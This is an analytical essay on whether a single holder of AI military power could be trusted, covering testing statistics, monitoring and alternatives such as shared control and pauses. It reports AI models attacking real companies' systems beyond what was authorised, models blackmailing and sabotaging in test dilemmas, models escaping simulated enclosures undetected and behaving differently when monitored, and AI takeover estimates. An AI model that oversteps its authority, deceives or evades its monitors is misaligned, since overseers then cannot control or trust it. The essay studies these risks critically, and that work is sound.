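If an AI fails in a fraction *p* of situations, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would have made this less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit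 to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials.

The failure rate per decision has to be far lower than *m*, because an AI makes many decisions. Keeping *m* at or below 26% over a century requires a yearly risk of about 0.3%. If the AI made 1,000 decisions a year that could each end in catastrophe (an invented figure), it could fail in only 3 out of every million. Showing that would take a million trials without a failure.

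An AI company can afford to run a million trials, but making them different enough from one another is much harder. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often the security company Gray Swan found models cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the lowest rate is 80 times 1 in 10,000, but none of these rates is an estimate of *m*, because cheating on a task is much less serious than an AI turning on its holder. If a flaw appears in 5% of the kinds of situation an AI will meet, 25 randomly chosen scenarios will miss it 28% of the time, even if the tester runs each one a million times.

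### Why command of an army defeats this reasoning

The rule of three assumes that the trials come from the same mix of situations as real use. A driverless-car company can meet this assumption by testing its cars on the streets where they will later carry passengers. Nobody can safely test an AI by giving it the world's only army, because they could not take the army back if the test went badly. A simulated war gives the AI no real opportunity to take power, so an AI that would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 60% will not rebel in any exercise where it knows that chance is zero.

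If the AI recognises tests, extra trials may provide no further evidence that it is aligned. Suppose that, before testing, the AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned AI always passes. The chance that a passing AI is aligned then depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to pass.

| Chance that a misaligned AI passes | Chance that an AI which passed is misaligned |
| --- | --- |
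| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

An AI that spots every test and behaves well in it stays in the top row whether it faces 30 trials or 30 million. If it failed to spot one test in 100 and misbehaved in those it missed, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. This again assumes the tests are independent, but tests built by the same people may share a feature that gives them away.

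Some researchers are optimistic about alignment because they expect developers to learn from failures after release. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and still be fine, because no new model will bring a decisive strategic advantage. That may be a good argument about chatbots, but a sole holder's AI has the advantage he rules out, so a single failure could be final.

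### Four incidents that testing did not predict

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests. The instructions for each model described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each by a single copy of Claude working for 10 to 34 hours.

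Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth in transcripts that this review had missed. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

The implied failure rate depends on the denominator. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The first search found three incidents across six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it covered. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A government could truthfully quote the 1 in 69 million figure, but most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no comparable opportunity to cause harm, so they are weak evidence of what it does when it has one.

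Anthropic identified two faults. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely than the copy in the incident to judge it real. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

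An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Here the models treated reality as a test and behaved badly. People usually worry about the reverse, that an AI will recognise a test and behave well until it is over. An AI in command of missiles could make the same mistake as these models without wanting power. If it decided that a real crisis was an exercise, it might launch a strike it would have refused to launch had it believed the war was real.

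Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. They do now, but Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in a separate incident during its own testing in July, models took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the test, though no real-world harm resulted.

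Some evidence is also reassuring. Anthropic found no hidden goals, attempts at concealment or coordination between copies in its four incidents. The safeguards on one of its commercial models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In the recreated scenario, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm about 30% of the time instead of 80%. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real situations.

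### Whether good training carries over to new situations

Testers cannot reproduce the situation that matters, so the holder needs the AI's good behaviour in familiar situations to carry over to that one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. They put older Claude models into fictional dilemmas where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

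Researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, which lowered its rate of bad behavior only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

The most efficient training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. These conversations worked as well as the larger set with about a 28th of the text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable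 AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later rounds.

A developer can make a test useless by training an AI on cases that resemble it. Training on cases like those in the blackmail test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues caution that training this way makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect.

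Their more hopeful results also have limits. Giving good advice and acting well are different, but a fictional office dilemma is far closer to either than to commanding an army. The training might also have made the models more likely to identify a scenario as a test. In one of the dilemmas, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to depend partly on the Claude character, so a defence ministry that gave the model a new name and role could lose some of that behaviour.

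Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models, was less hopeful in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since some training carries over and much of it doesn't. Anthropic had adopted some of the better methods before Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but both models still attacked real systems. For a low *m*, a holder would have to know in advance which training will carry over to a position no AI has ever held, and no experiment has come close to showing that.

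### Whether monitors would catch a failure

A holder who can't prove beforehand that an AI is safe might monitor it in use and stop it in time. Usually another AI does the monitoring, reading the first one's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

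One such property is that models need to write their reasoning down. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

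In another experiment, models tried to escape simulated enclosures while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The developer's safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. 凤凰网 reports that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

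OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that models better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. Later training, and training on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over what its written reasoning reveals. The measures are imperfect, by the researchers' own account, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

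Even honest-looking reasoning can fool a monitor. Anthropic ran new monitors on the records of its own incidents. One type, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but their designers built them already knowing what had happened.

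The alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity directly, and Lindsey describes his team's shift towards this approach. In principle, it could expose a misaligned AI that behaves perfectly in every test, but the evidence it currently provides is often weak. In the Mythos 5 case, the evidence only weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

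Weak monitoring affects *m* because the holder finds out about a rebellion too late and because an AI considering one has a better chance of success. An alarm is also little use if the AI that set it off commands every force that could respond.

### Christiano's estimate and its critics

Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he said that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". By takeover, he means that AIs would run the world as humans do now, and that stopping them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the American military.

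He argues that because developers reward models for high scores, models learn to pursue them, and increasingly cheat and deceive people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

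Christiano says that no quantitative model or set of past cases supports any particular number. In an interview summarised by the blogger thezvi, he estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He put the risk of losing control in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

The coin-flip estimate covers takeover by any AI in a world that is moving very fast, so it is not an estimate of *m* for a sole holder, and part of it belongs in *s*. But a holder that had just won a race would have developed its AI in conditions much like those he describes. If its *m* were 50%, with *t* at 20% and *h* at 15%, concentration would be safer only if *s* were above 66%.

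Two sceptics of technological doom, who say they are not AI experts, argue in Breakthrough Journal that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They say all the well-known incidents happened in settings meant to push models to their limits, as test pilots push prototypes. They also think misalignment is an incoherent idea, because people call an AI misaligned both when it disobeys and when it obeys a bad order.

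They are right that safeguards were off, which makes the incidents a poor guide to the risk from ordinary products. An army's AI, however, would need the abilities that cyber safeguards block. Their objection about obedience is a good reason to keep *h* separate from *m*, but it doesn't eliminate either risk.

thezvi, who shares much of Christiano's worry, thinks many people will doubt that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could snowball. An AI might get its reward and lose interest, be put off by the risks, or act so clumsily that people notice in time. Other researchers have lowered their estimates. In January, Transformer reports, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. The author of evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's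 staff, finds most current models pretty well aligned and remains very worried about future ones.

So informed people's estimates differ by a factor of about ten, although Dalrymple's figure is for extinction and Christiano's is for takeover. The incidents can't resolve this disagreement, because they show that current models sometimes do serious harm in pursuit of a task, and the disagreement is mostly about what far more capable models would do with a real chance of taking power.

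### When a model fails its developer's standard

In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, an OpenAI spokesperson says new safety requirements could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson says the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. For example, a developer could test a new model against its own alignment standard, find that the model falls short, and shelve it.

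The failure would be better evidence that the test works than many passes would be, because a test that no model ever fails may be too easy. It would also show that a newer model can be less well aligned than its developer expected, so a low *m* for one version may not hold for the next. The risk would remain if the company kept using the model internally. The Anthropic spokesperson quoted by IBTimes UK accepts that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

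If the developer later released a successor that passed, a judge would want to know what had changed and how many versions had failed first. Without the number of failures, the pass is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If the developer keeps adjusting and retesting the model without fixing the flaw, the chance that it passes within five attempts is 67%.

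### What to ask before accepting a claimed *m*

Suppose a government announces that the *m* of its military AI is 5%. A judge should first find out what the 5% covers. If it applies to one version, and the government expects to use ten versions in succession, the total risk could be 40% if the versions' risks are independent. The judge should also check whether the figure describes the AI with its safeguards on, and whether it allows for a rise in the AI's chance of a successful rebellion.

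The government should then show that its auditors can recognise a misaligned AI. Researchers already train misaligned models on purpose to study them. An outside group could mix such models with ordinary ones and ask the auditors to pick out the misaligned ones. With the 50% starting point used earlier, the auditors would have to catch seven out of seven misaligned models to bring *m* below 26% with reasonable confidence. They would have to catch about 1,000 without a miss to bring it below 0.3%, the limit when *s* is 10% and *t* and *h* are both 5%. Even then, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arose in training, especially in an AI cleverer than its auditors.

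Outsiders also need access to more than the finished model. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months checking four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
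- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These are sensible claims to check for a military AI too. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are less satisfactory. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said this would make it easy to hide things. Under Anthropic's agreement with the research group METR to investigate its four incidents, employees can share confidential information and METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. A defence ministry would probably give outside investigators less freedom than either company does.

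Some signs suggest that a claimed *m* is too low:

- *The test resembles the training.* The score may have improved without much change in behaviour elsewhere.
- *The evidence is the AI's own account.* In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After further tests, it withdrew that explanation.
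- *The developer counts runs instead of kinds of situation.* Millions of easy transcripts can hide an 80% failure rate in the few that matter.
- *People who know the tests well are leaving.* David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, as thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, recounts.

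A single figure without a range is also suspicious. If the government can't say what evidence would raise its figure from 5% to 20%, it probably chose the number instead of estimating it.

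## Looking for an option better than either

Herd calls a sole holder of AI military power the best of several bad options. That can be true only if no better option has been left out, and so far the only alternative compared has been letting that power spread. Governments could also share control, monopolise only the most dangerous abilities, delay superintelligence, or give authority to an AI with good values.

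### Shared control by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for sharing control is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The nonprofit, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do this through slower research, more openness from AI laboratories, and power spread across more companies and countries.

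Neither government would have to trust the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and by finding the data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of the chips. These chips would all go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's work. China might hide the remaining 1.5%, but the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with them.

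Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. The companies would have to publish how they train their AI. Progress would stop for several years once AI matched top human experts, and the pause could continue until alignment was solved.

If the agreement holds, *t* falls because neither country has to fear that the other will suddenly overpower it. *h* falls because no president or company has the only advanced AI, and *m* falls because researchers have a decade to work on alignment. Letting more companies and countries catch up would normally raise *s*, but none of them could go beyond the agreed level. Even so, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15% and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something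 like it at 5–20%.

#### What happens if the agreement breaks

Arms agreements often lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. If Plan A collapsed, the race would restart with far more computing power than when it stopped.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out how much faster that race could be. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement forbids them to run, so a cheat could start using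 them at once.

Plan A relies on a threat to prevent this. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres. This resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, except that both countries would deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

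Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Under Plan A, the punishment for cheating is an attack, and fear of retaliation could deter a government from launching it, as it deters nuclear attacks. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and join the race. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would be most of the economy by the late 2030s. Evidence of cheating would probably be harder to interpret than a missile on a radar screen, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

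A possible fix is to let AI bomb the data centres without human approval. But a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, so this would move part of the risk into *m*. Another approach is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. The race could then restart only at about its old speed, though better software is easier to steal or hide than a data centre. Software progress may also lead to AI whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had.

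#### Whether China and the United States would agree

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects China to accept the agreement because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control. The same tie gives the United States a reason to refuse. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power by 2040 and China has 20%, a much smaller gap than today's. If the agreement then broke down, China would have a better chance of becoming the sole holder. Forethought considers this a serious drawback but thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more.

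So far the two governments have promised very little. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

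A channel for reporting incidents could stop a runaway AI from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, which would slightly lower the risk of accidental war. None of these steps limits chips or training, or lets either country inspect the other.

#### Whether a joint body is a sole holder

Nobody outside the agreement could resist the United States and China acting together. A coalition that outsiders can't resist is a sole holder by the definition used here, and *h* then depends on what its members want. Kokotajlo answers that several countries and many companies would have advanced AI, and that the public would know which values developers had put into it. That helps as long as the members are willing to oppose one another.

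They might prefer a bargain in which each lets the other rule at home as it likes. An auditor who checks that no one is building superintelligence in a foreign data centre has no duty to protect the people who live near it. The equipment used for these checks might also let governments read what citizens ask their AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge that Plan A amounts to a "global panopticon". Counting chips is much less intrusive than making everyone wear Bostrom's neck tag, but rules about who may read the conversations would need separate enforcement.

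### A coalition of democracies

Amodei has suggested a different group of partners, democratically elected governments. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give Anthropic's technology to the government, he said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, according to Obsolete. He proposed "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments and said it would take years to arrange. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes Amodei's earlier proposal for democracies to coordinate AI development, chip exports, safety standards and defensive uses of AI.

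Several governments are harder to capture than one. Suppose five democracies share control of the AI, and each has an independent 40% chance of being captured by a small group, the figure used earlier for a sole holder. If any three can direct the AI, the chance that small groups control it is 32%. If all five must agree, the chance is 1%, but any one government could then block action in an emergency.

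These votes protect nobody if one member can take the machines. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and the European Union's at 5%. If an American president could seize the data centres on American soil, the risk would again be at least 40%. The *Blueprint* proposes that mid-sized powers develop advanced AI together. That would make them less dependent on the United States but also add another project that could build a misaligned AI.

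A coalition of democracies does little to reduce *t*, because China would be outside it and would have the same reasons to fear it as to fear the United States alone. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown that would include such coordination, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described his proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. Obsolete makes the more basic objection that a democratic process would begin by asking voters whether they want anyone to build such AI, and that no company has asked them.

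### A monopoly on only the most dangerous abilities

Most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons, so governments could restrict only the few abilities that threaten civilisation, such as designing germs or disabling a country's power grid, and leave the rest widely available. Nuclear policy is the closest precedent. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons, while the other members agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology under inspection. Four states outside the treaty now have nuclear weapons, but no terrorist group does.

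AI companies already restrict some abilities in this way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

A limited monopoly mainly lowers the part of *s* that comes from small groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small groups have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that misaligned AI and rivalry between states bring *s* to 50%. If restrictions remove nine-tenths of the danger from small groups, *s* falls to about 31%. With *t* at 20% and *h* at 15%, the risk under a sole holder is 32% even if its AI is perfectly aligned, so the limited monopoly is slightly safer.

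This works only if several governments hold the restricted abilities or nobody does. An AI that can disable any country's power grid is what a state needs to overpower its rivals, so a government that alone had such abilities would be close to becoming the sole holder of AI military power. If several governments have them, those governments could still go to war with each other. The leading AI companies and every state able to build advanced AI would have to accept the restrictions, including states that don't get the restricted abilities.

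Safe abilities are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. A model that can design a vaccine can also provide much of what an attacker needs to know about viruses. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restricting closed models alone gives governments little time to prepare. Once small laboratories can train dangerous models, restrictions on synthetic DNA and other physical supplies will matter more than restrictions on AI.

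#### AI that refuses to help seize power

Governments could also require any AI with military uses to refuse unlawful orders and to refuse to help with attempts to seize power. It would follow other orders, so its developers wouldn't have to give it a complete set of good values. Its refusals would restore some of the protection against coups that human soldiers provide.

Refusal could reduce *h* substantially. Suppose it cuts the chance that a small group captures the holder from 40% to 10%. If permanent rule by a small group counts as a catastrophe, *h* falls from about 41% to 11%. With *s* at 50% and *t* at 20%, no AI is good enough to justify a sole holder when *h* is 41%. When *h* is 11%, concentration is safer if *m* is below 30%.

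But a leader who controls parliament can change the law before giving the order, so an AI that checks only legality may still help him. To recognise a lawful order as an attempt to seize power, an AI would need political judgement, and wrongly refusing an order during a war could leave a country undefended. The leader might also retrain the AI or replace it with one that obeys.

An AI that resisted retraining could stop this leader but would be hard to correct. It seems safer to have the AI refuse the order but still accept shutdown, and to require several independent bodies to approve any retraining. Parliament, the courts and an outside auditor might each hold part of the cryptographic key needed to change the model. The government would have to accept these limits before it gained overwhelming power, and auditors would need to know that the government had no unrestricted copy of the model.

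### Delay

Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI development by even a year or two, and using that time for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement. Many people in the industry want at least the means to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints a July letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those means.

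Anthropic took some steps on its own in November. It postponed the long first stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

These measures delay AI progress by much less time than they last. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The 14-day wait may do little more, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 14 days with the old one produce as much progress as about 12 days with the new one, so the wait sets research back by only about two days. A 90-day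 wait would set it back by 15.

Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. In an October filing for investors, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes some delay did occur.

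#### Whether China would catch up

The United States could slow AI development without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models, published ideas and proven techniques, so they have less to copy if American companies advance more slowly.

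If American companies instead keep developing AI at full speed but release finished models six months later, Chinese companies lose up to six months of new models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap between American and Chinese AI might even widen. The delay gives testers more time, but it could move the world closer to a sole holder and make a preventive attack more tempting. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow progress itself and reduce the United States' lead.

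#### The case for a longer pause

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now and continue only once they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when necessary. Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a few months because some failures stay hidden and developers may have to restart training several times. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research.

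Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. Such an agreement would hold down *s*, *t* and *m* together, and inspectors would have fewer permitted projects to check than under Plan A.

How long a pause should last depends on how fast researchers make progress and how likely the agreement is to collapse. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a fifth with each year of safety research. If the pause collapses, a hasty race follows with a 60% risk.

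| Length of pause | Risk if the pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each year | Risk if the chance is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 35% | 33% |
| 7 years | 25% | 14% |
| 15 years | 33% | 10% |
| 25 years | 43% | 13% |

With a fragile agreement, a pause of about seven years is best, because after that the danger of the agreement collapsing grows faster than research reduces the risk. A more reliable agreement justifies a much longer pause. A pause would do worse than the table shows if nobody used the time for safety research, and better if some of that research still helped after a collapse.

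thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. As thezvi points out, that is an objection to pausing alone. It doesn't show that a pause including China would be undesirable. But neither government seems eager. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a "Cold War playbook".

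Even a successful pause doesn't determine who will hold AI military power when it ends. The pause lowers *h* only if governments use it to build inspection systems and divide command over their armies. One of them could instead use the time to prepare to seize sole control.

### Giving authority to AI with good values

Late in 2026 people in the industry began arguing about "handoverism", the idea that humanity should let AIs take charge. According to thezvi, Dean Ball calls it a "silent consensus", and the alignment researcher Jan Leike denies that it is one. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that handing government to AI is "a terrible idea" and that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also wrote that people should not accept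 a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

An AI with good values could avoid both a cruel ruler and a war among many powers, and Herd and cousin_it would both prefer it to either outcome, though few executives defend the idea in public. Obsolete opposes a handover but accepts that AI should make some decisions that it makes better than people do. For example, if robot surgeons became much safer than human ones, letting people operate could become unethical.

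Removing the human holder would bring *h* close to zero. With *s* at 50% and *t* at 20%, the highest permitted *m* would rise from 26% to 38%. But *m* would have to cover every mistake in the AI's values, and *h* would stay above zero because whoever trained the AI could choose its values or hide a loyalty in them. People would also have to be able to take the authority back, since a permanent handover is itself a catastrophe by the definition used here.

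Giving an AI temporary authority would be safer only if people could still end it. A government might let an AI run the electricity grid for a year and then decide whether to renew its authority. Amodei draws a similar line between AI that drives a car or designs a drug and AI that runs the world. But if AI runs the grid, the factories and the army, people may not be able to take control back when the year ends. Other states would also have to accept the AI's authority, and a government that distrusted an AI trained by a foreign company would have a reason to attack before the handover.

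thezvi doubts that anyone has a stable way to avoid one. He thinks the alternatives people suggest either involve something worse or would fall apart, and the only exception he knows is not to build superintelligent AI at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AIs, with human monitoring, could stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from becoming dangerous. thezvi replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

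A writer at OpenAI known as roon argues that the organisations that commit most fully to AI have been the most successful, whatever their original goals. A general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. This pressure makes it hard for a single company or country to keep holding back, but it is much weaker when states can verify that their rivals are holding back too. Avoiding a handover therefore depends largely on whether shared control or a pause is possible.

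### How a feasible alternative changes the argument

If a better option is available, its risk replaces *s* in the formula for the bar. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk for Plan A, far below the 32% risk from a sole holder with a perfect AI when *t* is 20% and *h* is 15%. If *t* and *h* were only 5% each, concentration could still be less risky than Plan A, but the highest permitted *m* would fall from 45% to about 6%.

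Supporters of a sole holder can answer that an option is not available if nobody will adopt it. But their own option must also be achievable, and the leader would first have to overcome every nuclear deterrent without a ruinous war.

An unlikely agreement can also be worth trying for. Suppose the AI of a would-be sole holder has an *m* of 10%, so that concentration avoids catastrophe 61% of the time, while Plan A does so 85% of the time. The chance of success needed to make Plan A worth attempting depends on what happens if the attempt fails.

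| If the attempt fails | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
| --- | --- |
| The leader can still become the sole holder, at the same risk | Any chance above zero |
| AI military power spreads, with a 50% risk | 32% |
| A faster race follows, with a 70% risk | 57% |

The top row covers talks that break down before the leader has slowed its work, and the bottom row covers an agreement that collapses after years of building chips. The AI Futures Project's 5–20% isn't directly comparable with these thresholds, because it is the chance that governments will adopt such a plan, allowing for the possibility that they never seriously try. A government that tried might have better odds. It could start by developing inspection equipment and proposing terms, which would give up little of its lead, and postpone the hardest concessions until it knew whether inspection worked.
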